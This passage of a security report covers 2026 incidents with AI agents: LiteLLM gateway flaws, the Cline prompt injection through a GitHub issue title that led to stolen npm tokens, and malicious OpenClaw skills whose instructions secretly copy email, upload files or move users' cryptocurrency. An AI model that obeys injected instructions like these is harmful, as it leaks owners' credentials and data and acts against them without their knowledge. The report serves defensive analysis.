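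Obsidian Security attributes the chain to code that repeatedly assumed an earlier part of the program had checked the user's rights. CVE-2026-35029 was similar. According to OSV's *LiteLLM* (2026), the function for changing the gateway's configuration required a login but not administrator rights. LiteLLM fixed the flaw in version 1.83.0, released on 30 March, but Palmer's *Warning Over High-Risk Vulnerabilities in Widely Used LLM Gateway Tool* (2026) reported a warning about it as late as mid-October.

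The table gives severity on the CVSS scale, which runs from 0 to 10. Different organisations assigned the scores under different versions of the scale, so small differences mean little. For example, OSV's *LiteLLM has SQL Injection in Proxy API key verification* (2026) rates the database flaw 9.3 under the newest version and 9.8 under an older one. *Security Update*, LiteLLM's notice on that flaw by Dholakia and Jaffer, lists the LiteLLM release that fixes it.

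| Flaw | What the attacker needed | Severity | First fixed version | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-42208, database query | Network access only | 9.3 | 1.83.7 | OSV; Dholakia and Jaffer |
| CVE-2026-42271, MCP test endpoints | Any valid key | 8.7 | 1.83.7 | MITRE |
| CVE-2026-42271 with the Starlette flaw | Network access only | 10.0 | 1.83.7, with Starlette 1.0.1 | *CVE-2026-42271 Chained with CVE-2026-48710* |
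| CVE-2026-59822, MCP login | Network access only | 8.2 | 1.84.0 | Averlon |
| CVE-2026-35029, configuration | Any account | 8.7 | 1.83.0 | OSV; LiteLLM |
| Obsidian Security's chain of three | An ordinary account | 9.9 | 1.83.14 | Obsidian Security |
| CVE-2026-145672, file reading | Network access only | 10.0 | 1.103.10, 1.104.8, 1.105.6 or 1.106.5 | OffSeq |

Assessors disagreed much more about CVE-2026-59821, a later flaw that let administrators run code through guardrails. LiteLLM's maintainers scored it 2.1 (low). Red Hat's *CVE-2026-59821* gives it 7.2 because the code could take over the whole gateway process. The low score makes sense if administrators are people the company has chosen to trust. But anyone could be an administrator on the roughly 295 gateways with a default key or no login, so Red Hat's score is more realistic for them.

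### Keys in the logs

In March 2026 LiteLLM exposed credentials without anyone attacking the interface. A program that calls the gateway sends its key in the Authorization header of each request. Some organisations had written guardrails that returned the complete request data. LiteLLM logged whatever a guardrail returned, so the log could include the header with the key in plain text.

According to LiteLLM's *Incident Report* (2026), dated 18 March, these keys could end up in the spending log, which administrators with the right access could read, or in OpenTelemetry traces, detailed records of each request that many companies send to a separate monitoring system. Anyone with access to that system could read the keys, even without rights on the gateway. LiteLLM rated the incident high severity and gave its duration as unknown, so an owner could not tell from the report how far back to search.

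Braintrust's *LiteLLM instrumentation may record provider credentials* describes a similar problem in the monitoring service's tracing add-on, which could copy provider credentials from LiteLLM calls into its own records. The fixed version records only request fields known to be safe. This is sounder than filtering out known secrets, because LiteLLM accepts provider-specific fields under almost any name. Neither fix removes keys from existing records.

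### Why a patch is not enough

Anyone who holds the master key can misuse even a fully patched gateway, because the key gives them an administrator's normal powers. An update stops further theft through the flaw it fixes, but copied keys keep working until someone revokes them, so keys need to be changed as well.

Owners received differing advice about replacing keys. After the database flaw, Dholakia and Jaffer told them to upgrade and, if strangers could have reached the gateway, to review the database's query history. They did not mention replacing keys. Clark told owners of any vulnerable gateway on the internet to replace every virtual key, master key and provider credential, even without evidence of theft. Clark's advice causes a day or two of disruption, but it is safer because a query history shows only the queries the database kept. An owner who replaces the keys before installing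 the fix may have the new ones stolen in the same way.

An exposed key also harmed LiteLLM's own maintainers. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026) reports that a master key exposed in May led to a malicious release in October. That release and the malicious ones in March help explain why some owners hesitate to install updates immediately.

### One gateway or many keys

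Without a gateway, the company with 200 developers would have to put provider keys on their laptops. If every developer had a separate key for each of the three providers, there would be 600 keys, all usable from anywhere. If the developers shared a few keys, one leak would force everyone to change keys, and the provider's bill might not show who had spent the money. LiteLLM can set a budget for each virtual key. It also records spending by key, user and team, so an investigator can search one log instead of three providers' records. According to LiteLLM, individual identities and spending limits can be kept even when several people share one agent.

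A gateway is risky because it stores many valuable credentials in one place. Clark notes that a single stored record often holds an OpenAI key with a five-figure monthly limit, an Anthropic key with administrative rights and an Amazon cloud credential. Clark compares stealing such a database to taking over a cloud account. Clark also finds that development teams often set up gateways without a security review, so nobody may be monitoring the server that holds these keys.

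A gateway greatly reduces the damage from the common accident, one leaked key, but it also creates a risk of exposing every key it stores at once. Events in 2026 gave little reason to think this risk is small for gateways on the public internet. Between April and December, researchers disclosed at least four ways to get past the login, and attackers exploited some of them within weeks or even days. All four required a connection to the gateway, so a company that keeps its gateway on an internal network shuts out most of the attackers described here and still has the budgets, revocable keys and log. It remains exposed to the kind of attacker Obsidian Security described, who starts with an ordinary employee's key.

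The company can also limit the risk of keeping its keys in one place by giving the gateway separate provider keys for each department and setting spending limits at the provider. Those limits apply even to a thief who has the master key. With these precautions, a central gateway is the better choice for an organisation with many users and several providers. A team of three with one provider gains much less from it and has to maintain a server that needed urgent fixes every few weeks in 2026.

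## The Cline update that installed a second agent

Cline is an open-source coding agent made by a company of the same name. Developers use it as an extension in editors such as VS Code or as a command-line program from the npm registry. On 17 February 2026, an outsider published a version of the command-line program that also installed OpenClaw. The outsider used one of the company's publishing tokens and did not need an open port on anyone's laptop. The token had probably leaked through another AI agent, which the company had set up to answer bug reports.

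### An issue sorter that could run commands

Anyone with a GitHub account can open an issue (a public bug report or request) on an open-source project. On 21 December 2025, Cline's maintainers added a workflow that started Anthropic's model Claude whenever someone opened an issue. Claude was supposed to read the issue, look through the code and post a first reply. The workflow ran on GitHub Actions, GitHub's service for automated jobs.

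Security researcher Adnan Khan found the flaw within days. He reports in *Clinejection* (2026) that one setting let any GitHub user trigger the workflow and another let Claude run commands on the machine hosting the job. The workflow also copied the issue's title directly into Claude's instructions. A language model receives its instructions and the material it works on as one stream of text, so a stranger could write a title that Claude would mistake for an instruction from the maintainers, an attack called prompt injection.

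Khan's test title asked Claude to install a package before continuing. The package seemed to come from Cline's repository, because GitHub makes changes in anyone's fork (a personal copy of a repository) reachable through the original's address. The package's install script ran as soon as Claude gave the command, so Claude had no chance to inspect it. The attack worked every time Khan tried it on a mirror of the repository. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680* (2026) reproduces an update in which Khan denies having openly tested anything on Cline's real repository.

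Newer models resist such titles better, but not reliably. *GitInject* (2026) reports that leading models increasingly refused direct instructions placed in issues and pull requests in its tests, but three of the five attacks of this kind still worked. In one, a workflow using Cline as its agent listed the owner's private repositories in a reply visible to anyone who could see the issue. In June, Microsoft's *Securing CI/CD in an agentic world* (2026) reported that the component Cline had used to run Claude on GitHub could expose a workflow's secrets when it processed untrusted content.

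It is therefore safer to assume that some injected instructions will succeed and to limit what the agent can do. Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026) takes much the same view, describing the setup as "functionally equivalent to giving every GitHub user shell access".

### From the build cache to the publishing tokens

The issue-sorting job could read the code and write to issues, but it could not change the code. The only valuable secret it could access directly was an Anthropic API key. The publishing tokens belonged to a different workflow, which built and released a test version of Cline every night.

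Both workflows used the same cache, where build jobs keep downloaded dependencies so that the next job doesn't have to download them again. On GitHub, any workflow that runs on a project's default branch can read and write that branch's cache, even if its developers never intended it to use one.

GitHub does not let a job overwrite an existing cache entry. But when a project's cache exceeds 10 gigabytes, GitHub deletes the entries that have gone unused the longest. An attacker who controlled the issue-sorting job could fill the cache with junk until GitHub deleted the genuine dependencies, then store altered ones under the same names. Before 20 November 2025, GitHub deleted these entries only once a day, which made the attack much harder. After that date, an attacker could replace the dependencies within minutes, in a single job.

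The nightly workflow would fetch the altered dependencies at about 2 a.m. UTC and run the attacker's code. It had the tokens for npm and for two editor extension registries, the VS Code Marketplace and OpenVSX.

These tokens could also publish ordinary releases. The two extension registries tie a token to the publisher, and Cline published its nightly and regular extensions under the same publisher. npm ties a token to a package, and Cline used one package for both kinds of release. Cline told Khan that its regular release process required a maintainer's approval, but someone with a token could bypass that process by uploading directly to the registry.

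### Khan's reports and an earlier attack

Khan reported the flaw on 1 January through GitHub's private reporting channel and by email to Cline's security address. Khan wrote again on 8 January and sent Cline's chief executive a direct message on 18 January. Khan emailed the security address again on 7 February and received only a ticket number. Khan published the findings on 9 February, and Cline removed the vulnerable workflows within 30 minutes. Cline later told Khan that its response time had been "unacceptable".

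Someone had already attacked Cline before publication of the unfixed flaw could alert attackers. In *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, Bargury (2026) recovered deleted activity from a public archive of GitHub events. On 28 January an account named "glthub-actions", with a lowercase L in place of the first "i", copied Cline's repository. Twelve minutes later it opened an issue whose title contained an injected instruction, then closed it after about five minutes. More test issues followed until 31 January.

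Khan had noticed traces of this activity but did not know who was behind it. Between 31 January and 3 February, several of Cline's nightly jobs failed in an unusual way typical of Cacheract, a cache attack tool that Khan had written and published.

The attacker probably got the idea from Khan's tests rather than from the February article. Khan had tried the injection in a public copy of Cline's repository, where the test titles were visible from 2 January, and the attacker's title closely resembled them. Even so, Cline had received the private report almost four weeks before the attack.

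Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026) dates the exploitation of the flaw to eight days after Khan's article. The workflow no longer existed by then, so the person who published the release on 17 February must have used a token taken earlier.

Bargury is highly confident that the owner of the "glthub-actions" account stole the token and published the release. The archive is good evidence for the 28 January attack, but the link to the release almost three weeks later is an inference from timing and method. SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised* (2026) notes that nobody has publicly confirmed how the thief obtained the token.

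### The wrong token

On 9 February Cline started replacing its credentials. It replaced the tokens for the two extension registries correctly, but at npm its staff deleted the wrong token and left the exposed one active. They then checked npm's page for managing the organisation's tokens, which showed none active because it did not list the exposed one. Plate (2026), in *Supply Chain Attack targeting Cline installs OpenClaw*, traces the exposed token to an npm user account, which may be why it was missing from the organisation's page.

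Cline had a chance to catch the mistake after an anonymous person emailed Khan on 10 February, claiming to have working npm and OpenVSX credentials for Cline. Khan forwarded the message. Cline replied the next day that it had replaced all its publishing credentials, that none of the old tokens were valid, and that it had checked its past releases and found no unauthorised ones. Cline later said the OpenVSX token was indeed invalid, so the sender was right only about the npm token.

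Cline's staff would have found the error at once if they had tried to authenticate with the old npm token. After the attack, Cline wrote to Khan, "You were right", and acknowledged that it should have investigated the warning more carefully.

### Why version 2.3.0 looked ordinary

The outsider published version 2.3.0 at 11:26 UTC on 17 February, which was 3:26 a.m. in California. Cline compared it with the previous release, 2.2.3, and found that the program file was byte-for-byte identical. SafeDep compared the releases line by line and found that the outsider had made two substantive changes, raising the version number and adding an install script, both in the file that describes the package to npm.

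The Cline program was the same in the new version as before, so a search of it for hostile code would have found nothing new. The install script contained one command, which used npm to install the latest version of OpenClaw from the same registry. Legitimate install scripts rarely install an unrelated program.

The script installed OpenClaw globally, outside any one project, so its command works from any folder. npm does not link a global package to the package whose script installed it, so updating or removing Cline leaves OpenClaw in place. OSV's *GHSA-9ppg-jx86-fqw7* (2026), a copy of the official advisory, lists removing OpenClaw as a separate step.

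### What the installation started

Published accounts differ on whether the script also left OpenClaw running. In *Cline Supply Chain Attack Detected*, a report for the security company StepSecurity, Likhith (2026) states that OpenClaw installs its gateway as a background service that survives restarts. Plate, of the security company Endor Labs, writes that the release did not install or start this service.

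OpenClaw's own instructions support Plate. *Install* gives npm users two commands. The first installs the package, and the second begins the initial setup and creates the background service. A copy of the guide from before the incident has the same two steps. The script in Cline version 2.3.0 ran only the first command. OpenClaw's package has its own install scripts, but if they created the service, owners would not need the second command.

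On most affected machines, the Cline update added files and a new command that nobody had asked for, but no gateway was running and no port was open. A fresh copy would also have had no model key or connected accounts, since the owner has to supply those. If a developer had already installed OpenClaw from npm, the script would only have updated it.

The same script would fail on many machines today. According to OpenClaw's newer documentation, version 12 of npm blocks install scripts unless the user allows them.

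### How far it spread and who noticed

Likhith reports about 4,000 downloads of the release over roughly eight hours. Plate reports 418,545 downloads of Cline's package in the 30 days up to 17 February, or about 4,650 every eight hours on average. The release thus seems to have reached about as many people and machines as normally download Cline in that time.

The number of affected developers is probably smaller than the number of downloads. One developer may download a package several times, and automated build systems and security scanners also download packages. Some users had also configured their package manager not to run install scripts. LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026), which summarises another site's article, treats every download as a separate machine in its headline. The script did run on some machines, though. According to The Hacker News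 (2026), Microsoft's threat intelligence team saw a "small but noticeable uptick" in OpenClaw installations that day and attributed it to the Cline release.

StepSecurity, which monitors new npm releases, flagged version 2.3.0 at 11:40 UTC, 14 minutes after publication. Its system detected that a user account had published the release by hand, whereas earlier releases had come from GitHub through trusted publishing. The release also lacked the provenance attestation that Cline's releases normally carried. Likhith says all earlier legitimate releases used trusted publishing, which is hard to reconcile with the long-lived npm token that Khan found in the nightly workflow. But Plate shows that a nightly build from about the same time had an attestation, so its absence from version 2.3.0 was unusual.

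Endor Labs' system detected the missing attestation, the change of publisher and the new install script by comparing the release with the previous one. This kind of comparison works even when the program is unchanged. Plate doubts that developers can make these comparisons by hand, because a project may depend on hundreds of packages that its developers never chose directly.

StepSecurity's quick detection did little for people who did not use its service. Cline published a clean version, 2.4.0, at 19:23 UTC, more than seven and a half hours after the alert. It then marked version 2.3.0 as deprecated, which does not delete the version but makes npm warn anyone who installs it. A rule that delays installing new releases for a day or two would have protected a developer for the whole period.

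### What Cline changed

Cline has stopped using AI to sort issues. It says that any future automation of this kind will have read access but will not be able to run commands. Its workflows with publishing credentials no longer use the shared cache. When staff replace a credential, they must now test that the old one has stopped working.

Cline now publishes to npm only through trusted publishing and has no long-lived npm tokens. The attestation on the nightly build suggests that Cline had already adopted trusted publishing before the attack, though Snyk describes the move as coming afterward. Cline had apparently left token-based publishing enabled. npm's documentation strongly recommends restricting tokens once trusted publishing works, because otherwise someone with a stolen token can bypass it, as happened here.

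Khan had also advised Cline to publish nightly builds under separate names with their own credentials, but Cline does not list this among its changes. The separation matters less for npm now that the tokens are gone. However, if nightly and regular releases share an identity on the extension registries, someone with a leaked token for those registries could still publish regular releases.

Cline also promised a formal process for handling vulnerability reports, with deadlines, and an outside audit of its build systems. These measures mostly concern how Cline builds and publishes its software, but in May a serious flaw came to light in a local server used by its command-line program. OSV's *GHSA-5c57-rqjx-35g2* (2026) says the server accepted connections from any website the developer visited, much as OpenClaw's gateway had, and rates the flaw's severity 9.6 out of 10.

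### Harmless package or foothold

Cline says the payload was "benign" and that OpenClaw "does not pose a security risk". Its reasons are that its file comparison found no hostile code and that OpenClaw is a legitimate project. Cline also checked every release on its four distribution channels between 21 December and 17 February and found no other unauthorised releases. Plate agrees that the impact was low and thinks the attack was more like a prank.

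Likhith argues that an agent with access to files, credentials and the command line gives an attacker a lasting foothold, whatever its makers intended. The argument depends on what OpenClaw can do once it is running, and two of its supporting points do not apply here. OpenClaw's instructions show that the script did not set up the background service. Likhith also cites CVE-2026-25253, the flaw that exposed the gateway's access token, but the script installed the latest version of OpenClaw, which already had the fix by 17 February.

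Snyk quotes the security researcher Yuval Zacharia, who argues that if an attacker can send instructions to the planted agent from outside, they need no purpose-built malware because "the agent is the implant". Security software might also overlook the agent, since many developers install OpenClaw deliberately. Such an attack would require a running gateway, a way for the attacker to reach it, and access to a model for the agent. The script in version 2.3.0 set up none of these.

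None of these accounts reports that anyone used a planted copy of OpenClaw. SafeDep found nothing in the payload that stole credentials or opened a back door. Cline's statement that nobody accessed user data appears to rest on the contents of the package, since Cline describes no inspection of users' machines. The contents are good evidence of what the script did on 17 February, but weaker evidence of what happened on machines where someone later started OpenClaw.

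The official advisory rates the release as low severity, while OSV's *MAL-2026-1380* (2026) and Snyk's *Malicious Package Affecting cline package, versions =2.3.0* (2026) list it as malicious. The OSV entry draws partly on reports from Amazon and Google. These classifications are compatible, because the advisory rates the damage and the other two entries warn people not to install something that an intruder published.

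The attacker's motive remains uncertain. Bargury found that the "glthub-actions" account had probed a test repository belonging to the software company New Relic the day before it attacked Cline, and concluded that the account's owner was a bug hunter giving a demonstration. The harmless payload and the anonymous warning to Khan fit this explanation. But a bug hunter would normally report the problem to Cline, not publish an unauthorised release to thousands of users.

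On the evidence, Cline and Plate are right that the release did little damage, and StepSecurity's description of OpenClaw as a foothold applies to a copy that somebody has set up and started. But Cline goes too far in claiming that there was no security risk. A powerful program remained on machines whose owners did not know about it and so had no reason to update it. The install script could also have run any other command with the developer's permissions, including one that copied credentials. Willison (2026), in a note also titled *Clinejection*, observes that the attacker did not take a more dangerous step.

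An attacker could have used the extension to spread something much worse. It had about five million installs, many of which update automatically, and the nightly workflow also held its publishing tokens. Anyone who stole those tokens around the end of January could have used them until Cline replaced them on 9 February.

The disagreement affects whether developers who received the update should replace their credentials. Plate sees no need to, but Snyk recommends replacing all those that were accessible on the machine. If OpenClaw was installed but never set up or started, removing it should be enough, because nothing in the release read or sent credentials. If its gateway has been running without the developer's knowledge, following Snyk's advice is safer.

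## Malicious skills in public registries

In early February 2026, anyone with a GitHub account at least a week old could publish on ClawHub, the public registry for OpenClaw skills, according to *ClawHavoc*, a report from Antiy CERT, the emergency response team of the Chinese security company Antiy. Attackers did not need a stolen token like the one the outsider used to publish the altered Cline release. ClawHub had almost no security review, and at the end of January attackers uploaded hundreds of skills that were harmful from their first version.

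### Harm in instructions and harm in scripts

A skill's main file, SKILL.md, contains written instructions. The model reads them in the same stream of text as the owner's requests, so an attacker can do harm through the instructions as well as through the skill's scripts.

*Do Not Mention This to the User* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an email skill whose instructions directed the agent to blind-copy messages to an outside address without asking or telling the user. The attacker needed no script because the agent already had permission to send mail. Another skill was a near-exact copy of a legitimate one for making presentations, with three added lines directing the agent to run a "backup" script that uploaded the user's files to the attacker's server.

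A scanner built for code could catch the second skill, because the upload is in a script. Such scanners look for known malicious files and suspicious function calls, and they usually treat text files as documentation. The email skill contains no code to examine. Its instruction to copy all outgoing mail isn't suspicious in itself, since a company might want the copies for its archive. To detect the harm, a scanner has to interpret the text, compare it with the skill's stated purpose, and detect that the skill's author wants to hide the copying from the user.

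Liu and colleagues labelled 632 problems in the malicious skills they confirmed, and 84.2% of them were in SKILL.md files. Attacks on the model were less common than this suggests, since those aimed at the agent's instructions made up about a third of all problems. Many of the SKILL.md problems must be commands to download and run outside code, because this technique accounted for a quarter of all problems while script files contained only 8.5%.

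Attackers often combine malicious code with deceptive instructions. In *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem*, a report for the security company Snyk, Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues (2026) found malicious code patterns in all 76 skills they confirmed as malicious, and deceptive instructions in 91% of them. The instructions get the agent to accept code that a careful person would refuse to run.

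### ClawHavoc

In the first large audit of ClawHub, Oren Yomtov, a researcher at the security company Koi, used an OpenClaw agent to help examine all 2,857 skills in the registry. Koi (2026) reported 341 malicious skills, each of which Yomtov had checked, and attributed 335 of them to a single campaign, which it named ClawHavoc.

A ClawHavoc skill looked like a useful tool with professional documentation. Its "Prerequisites" section said the skill would not work until the user installed a helper program. Windows users got a link to a password-protected archive on GitHub, along with the password. The protection stopped automatic scanners from looking inside. Mac users got a command to paste into their terminal, which showed a harmless-looking address and hid the real one in encoded text. The malware was on other servers, so a scan of the skill's files would not have found it.

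On Macs, the command installed Atomic Stealer, a program that criminals rent on Telegram for $500 to $1,000 a month. It shows a fake dialog asking for the system password, then copies Keychain passwords, browser data, SSH keys (which give access to remote servers), Telegram sessions, cryptocurrency wallets and personal files. The Keychain passwords could include the login for Claude Code. The Windows program could record keystrokes.

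The attackers chose subjects that would attract people with something worth stealing. Koi counted 111 skills for cryptocurrency users, 57 for YouTube and 17 that offered to connect the agent to Gmail and other Google services. Another 29 imitated the name of ClawHub's command-line tool to catch people who mistyped it, and 28 posed as automatic updaters.

The six malicious skills outside the campaign used other methods. Two were working prediction-market tools with one malicious line of code among hundreds of ordinary ones. That line ran whenever the user searched for a market and gave the attacker a live command line on the machine. A weather skill called rankaj read the file where OpenClaw keeps keys for paid model services and sent the contents to an outside address. It needed no separate malware because the credentials were in a readable file at a predictable location.

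By 5 February, Antiy CERT had found 1,184 malicious packages in ClawHub's history, published by 12 accounts. One account, hightower6eu, had published 677 and another 390, together 90% of the total. On 31 January alone, seven accounts published 386 malicious skills.

By 16 February, Koi's count of malicious skills had risen to 824, and the registry had grown to more than 10,700 skills. Antiy CERT's earlier figure is higher, probably because it includes packages that ClawHub had already deleted and may count several versions of one skill separately. Both totals cover all the malicious skills found, including some unrelated to ClawHavoc.

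### DeepSeek-Claw

Attackers also distributed skills outside the registry. In March 2026, the security company Zscaler found a skill called DeepSeek-Claw in a GitHub repository. It posed as a way to connect OpenClaw to DeepSeek's models. Its SKILL.md file offered several ways to install it, all of them harmful (Wani, 2026, *Malicious OpenClaw Skill Distributes Remcos RAT and GhostLoader*).

The automatic method for Windows silently installed a genuine, digitally signed copy of GoToMeeting together with a malicious library. GoToMeeting loaded the library because it had the expected name and was in the same folder. The library disabled two Windows security functions and started Remcos, a remote-control program. Remcos recorded keystrokes and the clipboard, and gave the attacker a command line. It also stole session cookies, which show a website that the user has already logged in. An attacker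 with a copied cookie can often enter an account without the second login step.

The manual method installed GhostLoader, which showed a fake password prompt in the terminal on Macs and Linux machines. It collected Keychain data, SSH keys, wallets and cloud service tokens.

A developer could run these commands, but so could an agent given the skill and asked to set it up, possibly without anyone reading the commands first. Wani lists 13 similar GitHub repositories, several named after other AI products. Screening on ClawHub would not have protected anyone who installed directly from these repositories.

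### Why the measured rates differ

Estimates of the share of skills that are malicious range from about one in eight to one in 600. In *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) also took a random tenth of SkillsMP, one of the two indexes that Liu and colleagues had examined, and counted the skills built to steal credentials. The percentages in the table are calculated from the counts.

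| Study | Skills examined | Where and when | How the researchers confirmed malice | Malicious skills | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Koi | 2,857 | ClawHub, about 1 February | Audit, with each finding checked by a researcher | 341 | 11.9% |
| Beurer-Kellner and colleagues | 3,984 | Every skill ever on ClawHub, to 3 February | Scanner, then manual review of some flagged skills | 76 | 1.9% |
| Chen and colleagues | 17,022 | Sample of SkillsMP, 12 February | Keyword search, sandbox test and manual review | 83, credential theft only | 0.49% |
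| Liu and colleagues | 98,380 | skills.rest and SkillsMP, January | Pattern search, sandbox test and two reviewers | 157 | 0.16% |

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues found a rate about 12 times as high as Liu and colleagues did. Much of the gap comes from where and when they looked. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues examined ClawHub just after the mass upload of 31 January. Liu and colleagues collected their skills earlier that month and used indexes that automatically list skills from public GitHub repositories. Many of those skills were probably written for their authors' own use, and they make the total much larger without adding many attacks.

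Liu and colleagues also used strict criteria to confirm that a skill was malicious. They searched the 98,380 skills for suspicious patterns, which left 4,287 candidates. They then ran each candidate for up to 60 seconds in an isolated container with fake credentials, and 762 did something suspicious. They counted a skill as malicious only if two reviewers independently judged it to be, which left 157.

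The method misses attacks that take more than a minute to start, so 157 is a minimum. In a sample of the rejected candidates, 1.9% were real attacks, which would mean about 80 more if the sample is typical. Another 93.2% contained triggers that had not fired within the minute, and the researchers did not establish how many of those were harmful. But even if all 4,287 candidates were malicious, the share of malicious skills would be 4.4%, well below Koi's figure for ClawHub.

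The figure of 76 is also a minimum, for a different reason. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues used scanners that found a critical problem in 534 skills (13.4%), but they did not have time to review them all before publication. Koi checked each of its findings and found 11.9% for the same registry in the same week. The true share on ClawHub was therefore probably near Koi's figure, and the gap between ClawHub and the two indexes much wider than twelvefold.

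Definitions explain little of the difference between the two teams' counts of 76 and 157, because both teams counted deliberate abuse and excluded mistakes. Both also counted republished copies of a skill separately, which makes their rates very sensitive to a few busy publishers. One publisher, who used a single template to imitate 85 brands, accounted for 54% of the malicious skills that Liu and colleagues confirmed. Without that publisher, their rate would fall to 0.07%.

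These rates don't measure the risk for someone who installs only well-known skills. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues also scanned the 100 most used skills on another registry, skills.sh, and found no critical problems.

### Careless skills

A skill can expose credentials accidentally. Chen and colleagues count a leak whenever a credential reaches a person or place that the skill neither declares nor needs for its stated job. They found leaks in 520 of the 17,022 skills they studied. Developer mistakes caused the leaks in 437 of these skills, and the other 83 skills were malicious.

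Chen and colleagues attribute 1,371 problems to error, and 1,007 of these involved a line of code that prints a key while the developer is testing. In an ordinary program, the key appears on the developer's screen, but an agent passes a script's printed output to the model, so the key becomes part of the conversation. It may then end up in saved transcripts, and someone who can message the agent may be able to get it by asking.

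In another 107 skills, the developers had written their own credentials into the published files. This puts the developers at risk, because anyone who reads the skill can use their accounts. About 72% of these cases showed signs that an AI coding assistant had helped write the code. Deleting the key from the original repository did not always help, because the key was still in more than 50 copies that other people had made.

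Intent is hard to judge from code alone, since a careless skill and a malicious one may both read the same key. A skill that connects to a model service needs the key and may print it by accident, but a weather skill has no reason to send a file of model keys anywhere. Chen and colleagues compared each skill's description with what it did in a sandbox. In 76.3% of cases, they could identify the leak only by examining the text and the code together.

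A registry can ask a careless developer for a fix, but it has to remove a malicious skill and look for others from the same account. After Chen and colleagues reported their findings, SkillsMP removed all 83 malicious skills, and developers fixed 91.6% of the cases with hardcoded credentials. Users need to replace an exposed key whether the leak was careless or malicious, and 466 of the 520 skills leaked credentials that an attacker could have used.

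Some popular skills also handle credentials carelessly. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues found no sign of malice in the skills.sh top 100, but 5% of those skills handled credentials unsafely, compared with 7.1% across ClawHub.

### What download counts show

On 26 January, before ClawHavoc became known, researchers showed how easily a harmful skill could appear popular by publishing one with a hidden instruction that could run code on the user's machine. MITRE reports that it reached more than 4,000 downloads within an hour, but links this to flaws in the registry's programming interface that created "a false sense of trust". The researchers may therefore have generated many of the downloads themselves, which makes the figure good evidence that the counter was unreliable but poor evidence that 4,000 people installed the skill.

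Silverfort's *Hijacking trust* describes a flaw that let any attacker move a skill to first place in ClawHub's ranking. Attackers could also inflate a skill's download count, so they could manipulate both of the signals that people would naturally use to choose a safe skill.

The available counts for real attacks are smaller. Antiy CERT found 60 malicious packages from one account still on ClawHub in early February, with a total of 14,285 downloads, or about 240 each. Snyk's *Inside the 'clawdhub' Malicious Campaign* reports nearly 100 installations of a fake version of the registry's command-line tool. This version was still available after ClawHub had removed the original fake.

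These download counts don't show how many victims there were. Attackers can inflate them, and security companies add to them by downloading skills for analysis. Downloading a ClawHavoc skill also did nothing to the machine until the user or the agent carried out the fake installation step. The counts can also be too low, because ClawHub's counter did not include anyone who got a skill from GitHub, as with DeepSeek-Claw.

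A download count gives a rough idea of how many people should check their machines. Antiy CERT advises users to review their recent skills, remove any malicious ones and replace all credentials connected to OpenClaw. Anyone who ran the "prerequisite" should also replace everything Atomic Stealer could reach, including browser passwords and SSH keys.

### Screening since February

In early February, ClawHub first responded by removing the skills by hand and letting users report others. If three users report a skill, the registry hides it automatically. Reporting helps only after users notice a problem, and three colluding accounts could presumably hide a harmless skill.

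Scanners that read the instructions came next. VirusTotal (2026), a Google-owned service that checks files for malware, announced on 2 February that it could analyse OpenClaw skills with a language model. The model starts from SKILL.md, follows the references to scripts, and summarises what the skill does in security terms. ClawHub now uses VirusTotal alongside ClawScan, its own model-based review, and blocks downloads of skills that they identify as malicious. In June it partnered with NVIDIA, which provides another analysis tool.

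Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, still found five malicious skills that ClawHub had not blocked between February and May. Two of them, published on 17 May for users of the trading site TradingView, relied on the same false prerequisite as ClawHavoc. The registry had passed one and had no verdict on the other. A third skill hid its malicious command at the start of a file and added 22 megabytes of filler, because many scanners skip very large files. The security company JFrog had publicly reported this skill in March, but users could still download it in mid-May.

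The remaining two skills contained no conventional malware. One posed as a financial adviser and told the agent to fetch a product list from the publisher's website before answering and always use its links, which earned the publisher a commission. The other had agents pool their owners' cryptocurrency in the publisher's wallet to promote a new token, which the publisher could buy first at the lowest price. A scanner looking for stolen passwords would find nothing in either skill, because the agents were making transactions with permissions their owners had given them. OpenClaw deleted all five skills and banned the accounts after Unit 42 reported them.

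A plugin that a scanner rates as benign may still store users' credentials. ClawHub's *ClawScan security* (2026) rates the plugin ClawLink as benign, with medium confidence, because its behaviour fits its description. The same page warns that ClawLink may store OAuth tokens for the user's Google account and other services, so users still have to decide whether they trust the company behind it.

In June, Manifold Security researchers found that ClawHub did not reliably show who had published a plugin. Plugin names can begin with an owner's name, such as @openclaw/, which suggests that OpenClaw made the plugin. *Scope Squatting on ClawHub Exposes AI Supply Chain Risks* (Underhill, 2026) reports that 557 of the registry's 1,508 plugins had such a prefix. Of these, 23 used @openclaw/ or @clawhub/ but belonged to unrelated accounts. ClawHub's rules prohibited this, but Help Net Security's *23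 ClawHub plugins squatting official scopes expose AI registry security gaps* explains that the registry had not reserved the official names for every package already published.

The 23 plugins came from 15 accounts, according to Heal Security's *23 ClawHub Plugins Abuse Official Org Scopes*. All of them ran code inside the agent's environment, and several could make payments or export the agent's configuration. ClawHub's scanner marked six as suspicious and passed the other 17, including one called @openclaw/security-gate that offered security reviews.

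Manifold's researchers reviewed all 23 by hand and found no malicious code. The 17 clean results were therefore correct about the code, and the number is little evidence of how well the scanner detects malware. The mistake concerned ownership, which the registry could have checked without a language model by comparing the prefix with the publishing account.

Manifold reported the plugins on 17 June. Within two days, ClawHub had delisted all 23 and created a procedure for disputing the use of a name. People could have installed the plugins because they trusted the official name, and one of the 15 account holders could then have added harmful code in an update.

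## Plugins that change after they have been approved

A reviewer approves a plugin based on its files at the time of the review. A user who installs it later relies on its name and download address, and whoever controls that address can change the files downloaded from it. Programmers call this a gap between the time of check and the time of use. An attacker can exploit it because the user has already agreed to the plugin and the agent will probably not ask again.

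The problem of plugins changing after approval is older than AI agents. Wordfence's *Developer Accounts Compromised Due to Credential Reuse in WordPress.org Supply Chain Attack* (2024) describes an attack on plugins for WordPress, the software behind many websites. Attackers got into the accounts of plugin developers who had reused passwords, then added malware to plugins that site owners already trusted. The malware created administrator accounts for the attackers and sent them data. The altered versions could have reached roughly 35,000 sites, though it is unclear how many installed them.

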